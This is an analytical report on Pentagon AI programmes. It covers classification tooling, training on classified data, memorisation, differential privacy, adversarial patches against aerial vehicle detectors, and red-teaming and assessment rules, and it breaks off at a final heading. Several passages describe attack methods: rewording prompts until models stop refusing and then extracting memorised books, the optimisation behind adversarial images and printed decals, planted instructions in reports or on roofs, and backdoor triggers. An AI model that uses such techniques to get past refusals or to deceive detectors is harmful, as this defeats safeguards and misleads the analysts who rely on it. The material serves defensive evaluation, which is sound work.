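The Pentagon has a poor record of classifying documents correctly. In an August 2026 notice, the Air Force admitted to high error rates and frequent over-classification, and put the backlog of paper documents at about 140 million pages. On 5 October, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that he allowed 180 days for a limited deployment, which gives a deadline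 of 3 April 2027. In late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) described the rollout as already under way.

If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, in which an official first determines that some kind of information is secret. Hundreds of officials now make these decisions using outdated software. A single reference would help retrieval because the tool could look up the current decision instead of relying on a label typed years ago, and one correction could reach every document it affects.

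A wrong decision would reach them just as quickly. If ACME mislabelled 1 per cent of the backlog, 1.4 million pages would have the wrong label. If one in ten of those errors made a page too widely available, that would affect 140,000 pages. These rates are illustrative, as the Pentagon has published none for ACME. It also did not immediately say which AI models the pilot would use, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026).

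Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling and that most information is not very sensitive. He worried that software might make mistakes faster, that allies with weak security might receive more of the results, and that an opponent could piece together secrets from many separately released facts.

The Pentagon could get most of the benefit at less risk by letting ACME raise a label automatically but requiring an official to approve any reduction. A label that is too low can expose a spy, and raising it later doesn't undo the disclosure, whereas one that is too high delays work until someone corrects it. For the paper backlog, officials could approve reductions in batches and read a random sample of each batch in full.

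### What a model remembers

Training puts some secrets into the model itself, whereas retrieval leaves them in documents, where software can check access each time. A training program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts the next token in each text. The model may learn some passages so well that it can reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. Someone can extract such a passage by typing its opening words and asking the model to continue.

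In the clearest recent demonstration, reported in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers gave four commercial models the opening of a published book and asked them to continue it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers had to reword the request until the model stopped refusing. They then kept asking for more, and counted only long passages that closely matched the book. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude, 76.8 per cent from Gemini, 70.3 per cent from Grok and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue.

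The researchers used different settings for each model and usually ran the procedure only once per book, so they warn against ranking the models by these results. They also note that extraction finds only part of what a model has memorised. But a famous novel appears on the web many times, in whole and in quotation, so a model can memorise it much more easily than a report that appears once. The experiment shows that a vendor's safeguards can fail to stop a model from reproducing memorised text, but it does not measure how often a model would leak intelligence reports.

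Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found that near copies of training text were roughly 24 times as common as exact copies in its models' output. A filter that compares answers with the original documents word for word would therefore miss most copies. Google saw no personal information in the memorised text. That is reassuring about models trained on public data, but training on intelligence reports would expose a model to far more names.

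### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure data centres, accredited for classified work, where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. A US defence official expected such models to be more accurate at certain tasks, according to the article, which is quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* adds that officials planned to begin with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. That trial can show whether extra training improves the model, but testers will learn little about leaks unless they also plant invented secrets and try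 to extract them.

By May, the Pentagon had approved eight companies' models for secret and more highly classified networks, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The models can answer questions about the data there, but permission to read the data does not authorise training on it.

Aalok Mehta, who directs a Washington research centre on AI and previously worked on AI policy at Google and OpenAI, objected that a model shared across the Defense Department could reveal secrets to staff without the right clearance. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military* notes that he was not worried about leaks to the public, since only the military would use these models. myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek summary of the article, gives his example of a model revealing an agent's name. The plan would also bring AI companies closer to government secrets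 than before.

Mehta's objection is hard to answer because nobody can sort a model's weights by compartment. If the agency trains one model on both SLATE and HERON reports, each report may slightly change millions of the same weights, so the agency has no separate HERON part to switch off when the analyst logs in. Any answer might draw on a HERON report. Unless the agency can show that such leakage stays below an acceptable limit, it has to treat the model and its answers as both SLATE and HERON. Anyone who steals the weights also gets whatever the model has memorised.

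Training the model to refuse does not provide such a limit, as the experiment with the books showed. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that steers the model's internal activity towards patterns that match the user's permissions. This may suppress many improper answers, but a determined user might still get one.

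Restricting a model to people with access to every compartment its data came from quickly excludes most potential users. Suppose an agency has 5,000 analysts and ten compartments, and each analyst has an independent 50% chance of access to each compartment. The chance of access to all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or one in 1,024, so about five analysts could use the model.

### Keeping compartments apart

The agency could train a separate model for each compartment. The analyst would use the SLATE model and never the HERON one, so a leak from her model would reveal only information she could already look up. But each model would learn from less data, and none could connect a dockyard message to the spy's report it confirms. Training a model for every combination of compartments would restore those connections, but ten compartments would require 1,023 models. Agencies can reduce the computing needed for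 training by sharing one public model across compartments and training only a small file of additional weights for each.

If an agency uses retrieval alone, it doesn't train the model on secrets. Staff can withdraw an analyst's access the same day or delete a false report, and the analyst can open the document behind each statement. Brian Raymond of the data company Unstructured argues similarly in The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* that analysts retrieve only what their job allows. In the same article, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls the choice of how much data to provide a Catch-22, because too much creates security risks and too little makes the tool less effective. Retrieval only eases that problem, because the model still hasn't learned the agency's jargon or the habits of an experienced analyst, and it can't use a report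 that the search fails to find.

Differential privacy is the only one of these methods that offers a mathematical limit on what a model trained on everything can leak. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) gives the standard definition, which dates from 2006. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

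Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one record can change the chance of any result. A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stricter limit, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceeding it. Suppose a model that never saw a certain report would name the agent by luck in one trial out of a million. With ε = 2 and ignoring δ, training on the report could raise that to at most e² ≈ 7.4 in a million.

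The usual method changes how training updates the model's weights. As *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the program separately calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a set size, adds random noise to the total and then updates the model. The size limit keeps any single example from having much influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

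Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, with ε = 2 for each stretch of 1,024 tokens. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no detectable memorisation but a remaining gap in usefulness. In Google's published scores, VaultGemma answered about 11 per cent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size answered about 40 per cent. This gap should be smaller if the agency starts from a finished public model and adds noise only while fine-tuning on its own reports. An official can't judge a model's privacy by ε alone, since *Empirical Privacy Variance* found that models with the same ε and δ can memorise noticeably different amounts.

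The limit also weakens when a secret appears in more than one record, because ε is multiplied by the number of records. If five reports name the agent, the ceiling rises from 7.4 in a million to e¹⁰ in a million, or 2.2 per cent. With seven reports it passes 100 per cent and no longer gives any protection. The agency can count everything about one agent as a single record, but then it has to add more noise.

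Differential privacy also stops a model from learning any fact that appears in only one report, and such a fact may be the agency's most valuable. It is better suited to teaching a model the vocabulary and layout of intelligence reports, which thousands of documents share. The spy's departure time should stay in the HERON store, where the software can check who is asking.

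## Deceiving models that read images and sensor data

To mislead the image model that counts ships for the analyst, an opponent has to edit the image file or alter the scene before the satellite passes over. Neither method changes the model's weights, as poisoning its training images would. The model takes no written instructions, so a planted sentence can't mislead it.

### How small changes produce a wrong answer

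A recognition model receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. A colour picture 256 pixels wide and high has 196,608 numbers. A very simple model might multiply each number by a weight and add up the results to get a score for "ship". If the weights average 0.001 in size and an attacker shifts every number by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 196,608 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 2. Nobody would notice the change to any one pixel, but the total may be enough to make the model miss the ship. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

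Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example. To make one, the attacker tries to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over every δ for which ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture and δ (delta) is the list of changes, one for each number in x. The model is f, so f(x + δ) is its answer for the altered picture. The correct answer is y, and the loss L measures how wrong an answer is. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest single change, ignoring its sign, and ε (epsilon) is the limit the attacker sets on it. This ε is unrelated to the ε in differential privacy.

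The attacker usually alters the picture in small steps. At each step, he calculates how a slight change in each number in the picture would affect the loss, moves every number a little in the direction that raises it, and trims any change larger than ε. This resembles training, except that he adjusts the picture rather than the weights and tries to raise the loss rather than lower it. The calculation requires the model's weights, but he can also use a similar model and hope that the altered picture deceives the target too.

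An intruder who can edit an agency's image files could probably do something more destructive than adjust pixels, as Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. Their one exception is when one service collects the images, another processes them, and the attacker alters them in transit between the two.

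An opponent without access to the files can still print a pattern and fix it to a vehicle. This patch covers a limited area but can contain any printable colour. The opponent may want the model to overlook the vehicle or to report vehicles that aren't there.

### Why printed patterns are harder to make work

An attacker who edits a file knows exactly which picture the model will receive, but a printed pattern has to work in pictures that nobody has taken yet. Designers therefore test the pattern on many training pictures, randomly turned, resized or brightened, and keep the changes to the pattern that help on average.

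A pattern is much weaker when it has to work on every vehicle and be printable, as Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) found in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They used computer-generated aerial pictures and a model that labels each pixel as vehicle or background. A pattern designed for a single picture made the model lose 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the pattern covered. The loss fell to 6.5 per cent when the pattern had to work on every vehicle, and to 3 per cent when it also had to be printable.

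Distance blurs the decal's pattern because each pixel in the picture covers more ground. The decal was 2 metres wide and 256 dots across. When each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, the decal is about 36 pixels wide, so roughly seven dots in each direction blend into one pixel. With the camera almost directly overhead, the attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres up, but less than 4 per cent of the time from 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, the success rate fell from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Light mattered less, with success rates of 17 per cent in the morning and 11 per cent in the evening.

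Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen, but this hindered the attack less than expected. When Shrestha and colleagues limited the design to colours they had measured from a real printer, the attack became stronger against some models and weaker against others. They tested two likely explanations and ruled out both.

### Tests with real vehicles and models

The best evidence that printed patterns can fool a detector viewing them from the air is *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, which reports tests by Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) at the University of Adelaide. They put a poster of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of ordinary cars, or laid three 3.2-metre strips on the ground around them. They filmed the cars from a building 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres, then ran the film through YOLOv3, a widely used detector that they had retrained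 on overhead pictures of cars.

The detector's average confidence that a car was present fell by 25 to 80 per cent, depending on the car, the light and the pattern. In one example, a car scored 0.914 without the strips and 0.288 with them. A detector set to report anything above 0.5 would have found that car only without the strips. The researchers published overall detection rates only as curves, because the rates depend on the threshold the user sets.

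These conditions favoured the attacker, because the researchers knew everything about the detector and designed the patterns using hundreds of pictures of the same street and car park. They printed only their optimised patterns, so the test can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of covering a roof with paper.

Hartnett's team, from RAND and Georgetown University, ran a harder test. They filmed a Jeep driving through the Californian desert in bright sun and dust, mostly from a drone at 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed patches 4 feet square to the Jeep and placed others along its route. They tested four versions of a detection model called Faster R-CNN, three of them retrained on satellite, aircraft or drone pictures. The researchers found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The Jeep was still detected as a truck with a patch on its roof.

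Close-up phone photographs of the same patches did produce false detections, so printing had not ruined them. The team suspected a problem of scale. When they shrank a patch to 89.5 per cent of its size in an edited picture, it stopped working. They had designed some patches on satellite pictures, at a scale that would have made them 48 metres wide, about 40 times the width of the printed version, and had trained only one patch to cope with changes of size. The result is strong evidence that carelessly scaled patches fail, but weaker evidence that patches would fail if an opponent designed them for the height of a particular drone.

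Tests on edited pictures help show how much the design matters. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part of the Adelaide work. Their physical figures match Adelaide's, so they aren't evidence from a second physical test. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

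| Pattern added to edited pictures | No pattern | Random pattern | Optimised pattern | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On car roofs | 56 | 20 | 6 | Woo and Lee |
| Strips around cars | 56 | 27 | 7 | Woo and Lee |
| Strips on two sides of cars | 56 | 40 | 11 | Woo and Lee |
| Large patch, aircraft pictures of cars | 45 | 27 | 0 | Hartnett and colleagues |
| Large patch, drone pictures of a military vehicle | 71 | 71 | 2 | Hartnett and colleagues |

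A random pattern on the roof accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost in the first row. In the last row, the random pattern had no effect, and the optimised design caused the entire loss. A physical test is therefore hard to interpret if it doesn't include a random pattern for comparison.

#### Newer detectors, and a model that takes text

Shrestha's team compared optimised decals with ordinary decals of the same size on four detectors, including the more recent YOLOv8n. In simulation, the optimised decals made the detectors miss 3 to 7 per cent of the vehicles they would otherwise have found, and the ordinary decals 1 to 5 per cent. Optimising the design added at most 2.6 percentage points, even against the one detector whose weights the team had used to create it.

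They then photographed printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, at distances chosen to imitate a drone's view. In all 21 pairs of pictures within the simulated range of heights, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the decal. If the decal worked 13.3 per cent of the time, 21 failures in a row would still happen one time in 20, so the test can't rule out the 12.1 per cent success rate that the simulation had predicted. The researchers warn against applying their result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

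They also attacked CLIPSeg, a model that marks whatever object a user describes in words. An ordinary cargo marking defeated it in about a third of cases, and the optimised decals did so in 42 to 56 per cent. When the description was "a vehicle seen from above", the model did not find any vehicle well enough to be worth attacking. An analyst who uses such a model should test several wordings before trusting a report that an area is empty.

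General assistants that accept pictures are also vulnerable because they can read words in them. An opponent might paint an instruction on a roof instead of designing a pattern, which would be a form of prompt injection.

### What GARD built and SABER is testing

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) and made the programme's tools for testing defences available to other researchers. They include a virtual testbed called Armory, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a dataset of pictures containing patches, and training materials. Armory lets researchers try a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario to see whether it still works (DARPA, 2021). The toolbox, which existed before GARD, also covers data poisoning and attempts to copy a model. Hartnett's team used it to build both their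 detectors and their patches.

DefenseScoop (2024) reported that GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. DARPA's Matt Turek said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses". DARPA acknowledges in *SABER*, the page introducing its next effort, that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown" and that nobody has demonstrated attacks on such systems in operational settings.

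DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a team that attacks complete military systems in realistic exercises, according to *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). The targets are autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. The team may tamper with the computer that runs a model as well as with what its sensors detect. The programme excludes language models, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), so it will reveal little about assistants that read pictures.

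AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes an early schedule of four months of planning, then nine months with four exercises, including repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles. DARPA announced a 24-month programme in March 2025, but companies were still joining a year later. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests, so the work should continue into 2028. DARPA appears to have published no results by late 2026.

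### What the defences cost

The most direct defence is to create adversarial versions of the pictures at each step of training and teach the model to label them correctly. In the best-known early measurement, published in 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT did this with small photographs of animals and vehicles. Accuracy under a strong attack rose from almost nothing to about 46 per cent, but accuracy on untouched pictures fell from about 95 to 87 per cent, which more than doubled the number of mistakes. These figures come from an old model and simple photographs, so an agency would have to measure the loss of accuracy in its own ship-counter. Training against tiny changes to every pixel also does not guarantee protection against a bright patch on a roof.

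A certified defence can prove that no patch up to a stated size will change a model's answer for a given picture. One design, PatchCleanser, masks different parts of the picture and runs the model on each version. If the masks are large enough for one of them to cover any permitted patch, and the model gives the right answer for every combination of two masks, no such patch can change the result. In 2022, Princeton University researchers reported that PatchCleanser was 83.9 per cent accurate on ordinary photographs, close to an undefended model, and could certify the answer for 62.1 per cent of them against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image. The method needs more computing because the model has to process each picture many times. It also suits large objects better than vehicles seen from high above, since a mask that hides the patch may hide most of the vehicle too.

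Other programs try to find a patch and remove it. Woo and Lee cite a 2025 comparison of such defences, which found that locating the patch accurately doesn't reliably restore detection. They also suggest checking consecutive video frames and looking again at any vehicle that disappears and reappears as a drone moves.

#### Combining sensors

A printed pattern that confuses a camera may not change a vehicle's heat or how it reflects radar. An agency can therefore compare visible-light images with infrared or radar, but how it combines the results matters as much as how many sensors it uses. Suppose that separate visible-light and infrared models each detect 90 per cent of vehicles and raise a false alarm at 5 per cent of empty sites, and that their errors are independent. Now suppose a printed pattern cuts the visible-light model's detection rate to 20 per cent.

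| Rule for reporting a vehicle | Ordinary vehicles found | Patterned vehicles found | False alarms on empty sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light alone | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| Either sensor is enough | 99% | 92% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 18% | 0.25% |

The "either" rule detects the vehicle despite its pattern, but it nearly doubles the false alarms and lets an opponent create a false target by fooling just one sensor. The "both" rule makes decoys less effective but still misses the patterned vehicle. An agency could sensibly use the "either" rule to decide where to look and the "both" rule before anyone treats an object as a target.

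Combining sensors works less well when the pictures come from satellites that pass hours apart, because the vehicle may have moved. If developers instead train one model on data from all the sensors, it may rely mostly on the clearest one, and an attack on that sensor could still succeed. An opponent can also add a heater or a metal reflector to a decoy, though each addition makes the decoy more expensive.

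#### What an analyst can catch

A person who looks closely at a picture will notice a brightly patterned poster on a truck. But analysts who review only the pictures the model has flagged will not see the vehicles it missed, so they also need to check a random sample of the rest. If a hidden vehicle appears in 50 unflagged pictures and analysts check 2 per cent of all unflagged pictures, they have about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of opening at least one that shows it. Checking the sample takes staff time, and officers working at the pace of the Iran war would be tempted to skip it.

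### Whether an army would bother

Hartnett and colleagues argue that researchers may have overstated the danger. Armies already have cheap decoys and camouflage, so a printed pattern matters only if it works better. A tarpaulin can hide a whole vehicle, and its users don't need to know which model the other side has. The comparisons with random patterns and ordinary cargo markings support this argument, since covering part of a vehicle often produced much of the effect by itself. However, Hartnett's team did not test camouflage or decoys in the desert, or compare their prices with that of a patch.

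Du and colleagues consider the threat realistic, and their best evidence is that the roof posters also worked on moving cars, cutting the detector's confidence by 66 to 71 per cent. Crews often have to remove a net before they drive, but a poster can stay on, and it is cheap to print once designed. The attacker needs to know the model, which is easier if the agency uses a public detector with few changes or if someone has stolen the weights.

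Whether a pattern can deceive a model depends largely on how large it appears in the image. In satellite imagery where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a patch 1.2 metres wide is four pixels across, which leaves almost no room for a design. A painted canvas 30 metres long on a ship's deck would be 100 pixels long. Images from low-flying drones show small patches in much more detail, so the risk is greater for those images and for satellite images of ships, hangars and other large objects.

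On present evidence, an agency should first test its image models against nets, tarpaulins and dummy vehicles, because opponents are more likely to use these than printed patterns. It should then test the models against printed patterns at the heights where its drones fly. SABER could help settle the dispute by publishing detection rates for the same vehicle with no covering, an ordinary net, a random pattern and an optimised pattern.

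## Testing, monitoring and recovering a tool

Security staff learn most by red teaming the whole tool, which means attacking it with permission as an adversary would. Putting a net or a printed pattern on a vehicle tests only an image model. The naval analyst's assistant combines an image model with a language model, a store of reports and an account that files summaries, and an opponent can attack several of these at once. Red teaming will still miss some weaknesses, so staff also have to monitor the tool in daily use and know how to repair it.

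### Building a test

Testers begin by writing down the harm they want to rule out, precisely enough to recognise a failure. A requirement such as "Nobody who plants one intercepted email should be able to keep a submarine out of the daily summary" shows them what to plant, what to ask and what to look for in the answer, whereas "The assistant should be secure" is too vague to test.

They then list the ways an opponent could cause that harm. A common starting point is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It groups attack techniques by the attacker's aim, such as getting access to a model, staying in the system or stealing data. Going through it helps a team avoid missing known techniques. But it covers only attacks that somebody has already used or demonstrated, so it won't include a method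 that a foreign intelligence service has kept secret.

For the analyst's assistant, part of the plan might look like this. SLATE and HERON are the two secret compartments from the earlier example.

| Harm | What the testers do | The tool fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The summary omits a submarine. | Put a report with planted instructions among 49 ordinary ones and ask the analyst's usual question. | The summary leaves out a submarine that the other reports mention. |
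| HERON material reaches someone with access only to SLATE. | Log in as that person and ask when the submarine will leave. | A HERON detail appears in the answer, in the shared memory or in a log she can open. |
| Somebody deletes reports. | Send a deletion request directly from the assistant's account. | The store accepts the request. |
| No summary arrives. | Flood the store with long documents. | The assistant misses its deadline. |

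The deletion test bypasses the model because a model that refuses to delete something today may try to tomorrow, and the deletion will still fail if its account lacks permission. Testing the model alone can overstate or understate the risk. The model may follow a planted instruction that the installed tool could never carry out, or it may resist every instruction the testers type but later receive one in hidden text that the tool's file converter passes along. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, worked because one message got past three barriers. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, the US programme for attacking battlefield AI, told DARPA that researchers haven't fully explored "how an adversary can combine these things to cause real harm".

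Testers also have to repeat each attack. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same planted paragraph can fail on one run and work on the next. If it works 5 per cent of the time, testers need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once.

A tool should be tested again after any change, such as a new model, a reworded standing instruction, another source of documents or an extra permission. A program can rerun every attack that worked before, but people should also write new ones, since a developer may have blocked only the exact wording of the old ones. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, argues that testing a system once and using it indefinitely no longer makes sense for models that do many tasks and change constantly. It also notes that a Pentagon strategy from January requires staff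 to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. A team that runs every test by hand would struggle to keep up. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a shared repository of tests for use throughout a model's life, which would at least save each military service from writing its own.

### What the exercises have found

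The Pentagon's digital and AI office ran a red-teaming exercise on language models with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, and announced the outcome in January 2025. More than 200 volunteers took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the armed forces. They tested three well-known language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot, using fictional cases instead of real patients' records.

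According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025), participants in the pilot reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, some related to patients' demographics. The Pentagon did not name the models or give details of the findings. It said that hiding the models' identities prevented bias during the evaluation. That is a good reason to hide the names from participants, but it doesn't justify withholding them after the evaluation is over.

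The 800 findings average about four per person, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without the number of attempts, and several people may have reported the same flaw. The exercise was a better test of everyday errors than of resistance to a foreign intelligence service. A clinician will notice if a summary omits an allergy, but probably has no experience of planting instructions in a file or stealing a password. As officials described it, participants worked with the models through realistic medical conversations and did not attack an installed tool with its own accounts and records.

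Officials planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and a playbook for other parts of the Pentagon. They should keep some test cases secret, because a vendor that has seen all of them can train its model to pass. The same office had run an exercise with a cash bounty in spring 2024, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. A bounty is more likely to attract skilled attackers, but it also encourages them to report whatever is quickest to find.

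SABER's design is more demanding. DARPA told bidders that the attacking team would receive different amounts of information about the system under test, which should show how much an opponent gains from stealing the system's plans. The team also has to consider several sensors at once, including colour cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) on a ground vehicle, and colour and thermal cameras on a drone. AFCEA reports that the early exercises should establish baseline measures for attackers and defenders.

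There appear to be no published red-teaming results from 2026 for SABER, GenAI.mil or Maven. The best recent figures come from attacks on commercial agents, such as the public competition in which every model tested was successfully attacked at least once. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* cautions that researchers have usually tested attacks on AI under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. The published attacks may therefore look more effective than they would be in the field, but the tests may also have missed weaknesses that appear only when sensors are dirty and crews are tired.

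### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose testers give the assistant 300 hostile documents and it handles all of them correctly. If each document independently has probability p of causing a failure, the chance of passing every test is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9 per cent when p is 1 per cent. A tool that fails at least 1 per cent of the time would therefore pass all 300 tests less than one time in 20, so 1 per cent is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the assistant's failure rate.

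The same reasoning gives a rule for any number of tests, n. The bound is the value of p at which a clean run has a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A hundred tests without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 3 per cent, and a claim that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000. One failure in 300 tests raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, and the testers would then need 473 tests in all, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

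If testers ask a tool 300 ordinary questions and find no leak between compartments, its true leak rate could still be almost 1 per cent. At that rate, a tool that answers 10,000 questions a day might leak almost 100 times a day, which could do a lot of harm.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the testers notice every failure. If the 300 documents are rewordings of only ten ideas, they may provide little more evidence than ten tests, for which the bound is 26 per cent. If the testers miss half the failures, the bound for 300 tests doubles to 2 per cent.

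#### An attacker who searches

Even a perfectly run test of this kind measures the failure rate only for documents like those in the test. That rate helps estimate how often the tool will fail by accident, but it is less useful for attacks, because an attacker chooses documents that exploit the tool's weaknesses.

Testing with randomly chosen attacks can understate how often a tool will fail against an attacker who searches for one that works. If 500 of a million possible wordings of a planted instruction work, a wording picked at random works 0.05 per cent of the time, and testers who try 300 have an 86 per cent chance of seeing none succeed. They would then correctly conclude that the rate is below 1 per cent. But a foreign service with a similar model can keep trying until it finds a wording that works, which takes about 2,000 attempts on average, or 33 minutes at one per second, and send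 the agency only that one. The failure rate for the hostile documents that arrive could then be close to 100 per cent. Testers at the US government's CAISI saw a milder version of this when the attacks they wrote for one particular model worked far more often than existing ones.

A backdoor is even harder to find by sampling. If its trigger is a string of ten random letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, and a program testing a thousand per second would need around 4,500 years to try them all.

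Testers should therefore search for failures as an attacker would, with time to learn from each attempt and, in some tests, access to the weights. They can report their effort as well as the outcome, for example that three skilled people with full access found no working attack in 200 hours. That gives a commander some idea of how much work an attack would take, although a foreign intelligence service can put in 20,000 hours.

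### The Pentagon's guide and section 1533

The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) contains the Pentagon's advice on testing and relies heavily on ATLAS for its list of threats. It treats a tool as a model plus an "infrastructure layer", the servers and software that host the model. Only the infrastructure needs an authorization to operate. Staff assess the model separately, then add the results to the file that the authorizing official reads.

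In each round of testing, staff scan the infrastructure for known flaws. If they find a serious one, they fix it and test the model again to check that it still works properly. If they can't fix it, the authorizing official can refuse authorization or approve the tool with a written justification and a plan for managing the risk. Adding a model to an approved system usually doesn't require a new authorization, but staff have to scan the new model, and the official may decide that the risk has changed.

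This arrangement lets an agency change models without repeating months of paperwork. But two acceptable assessments in one file don't show what happens when somebody attacks the assembled tool. The guide calls for tests in realistic, contested conditions, but offers "no one-size-fits-all answer" on how much evidence is enough. Most of it is advice that each part of the Pentagon can adapt. It does not apply retroactively, though staff should follow it when they upgrade or annually review existing tools. Two months after the guide came out, the Department of War (2025) announced a new five-phase process for managing cyber risk, which replaces the older framework's emphasis on periodic checks with continuous monitoring.

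Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), requires a team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to write a common framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing procedures, ethics and security, and set out how often staff should validate a model. It must also let the Pentagon reuse other agencies' assessments. Congress set deadlines of 1 June 2026 for creating the team, 1 June 2027 for the framework and 1 January 2028 for assessing every major AI system.

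By that last date, GenAI.mil will have been open for just over two years, and the models it started with may have been retired long before. The required contents include testing procedures and security requirements but don't mention red teaming, so the team could comply by testing the tool with a set of standard questions. The framework would be much better if it also required testers to attack the whole tool.

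The definition of a major system also leaves out some sensitive tools. A system counts only if at least 500 Pentagon users work with it each year and a compromise could do serious harm. An assistant for 40 targeting officers would not count, while a widely used personnel tool could. It's also unclear whether an agent built on GenAI.mil is a separate system. If it isn't, a single assessment of the portal might cover hundreds of thousands of agents with different permissions.

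The same act requires the heads of intelligence agencies to evaluate the AI their agencies buy or build, but gives little guidance on how, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*. The law firm also notes that section 1507 stops the Pentagon from eliminating the red teams that support operational testing unless it first certifies the decision to Congress.

#### What outsiders can't judge

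Much of the resulting evidence will stay secret. Under section 1533, the Pentagon briefs congressional committees, not the public. President Trump's NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), gave officials until 3 October to submit standard test methods "at appropriate classification levels", to be published only where appropriate. Outsiders who hear nothing about a tool can't tell whether it passed, failed or never faced a serious attack.

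Officials have a good reason to keep a working attack secret, because an opponent could use it against any unfixed copy of the tool. But they could publish how many tools they have tested, how many hours the testers spent, and what share of the serious flaws they have fixed and retested, without revealing how to break in.

### Watching a tool in use

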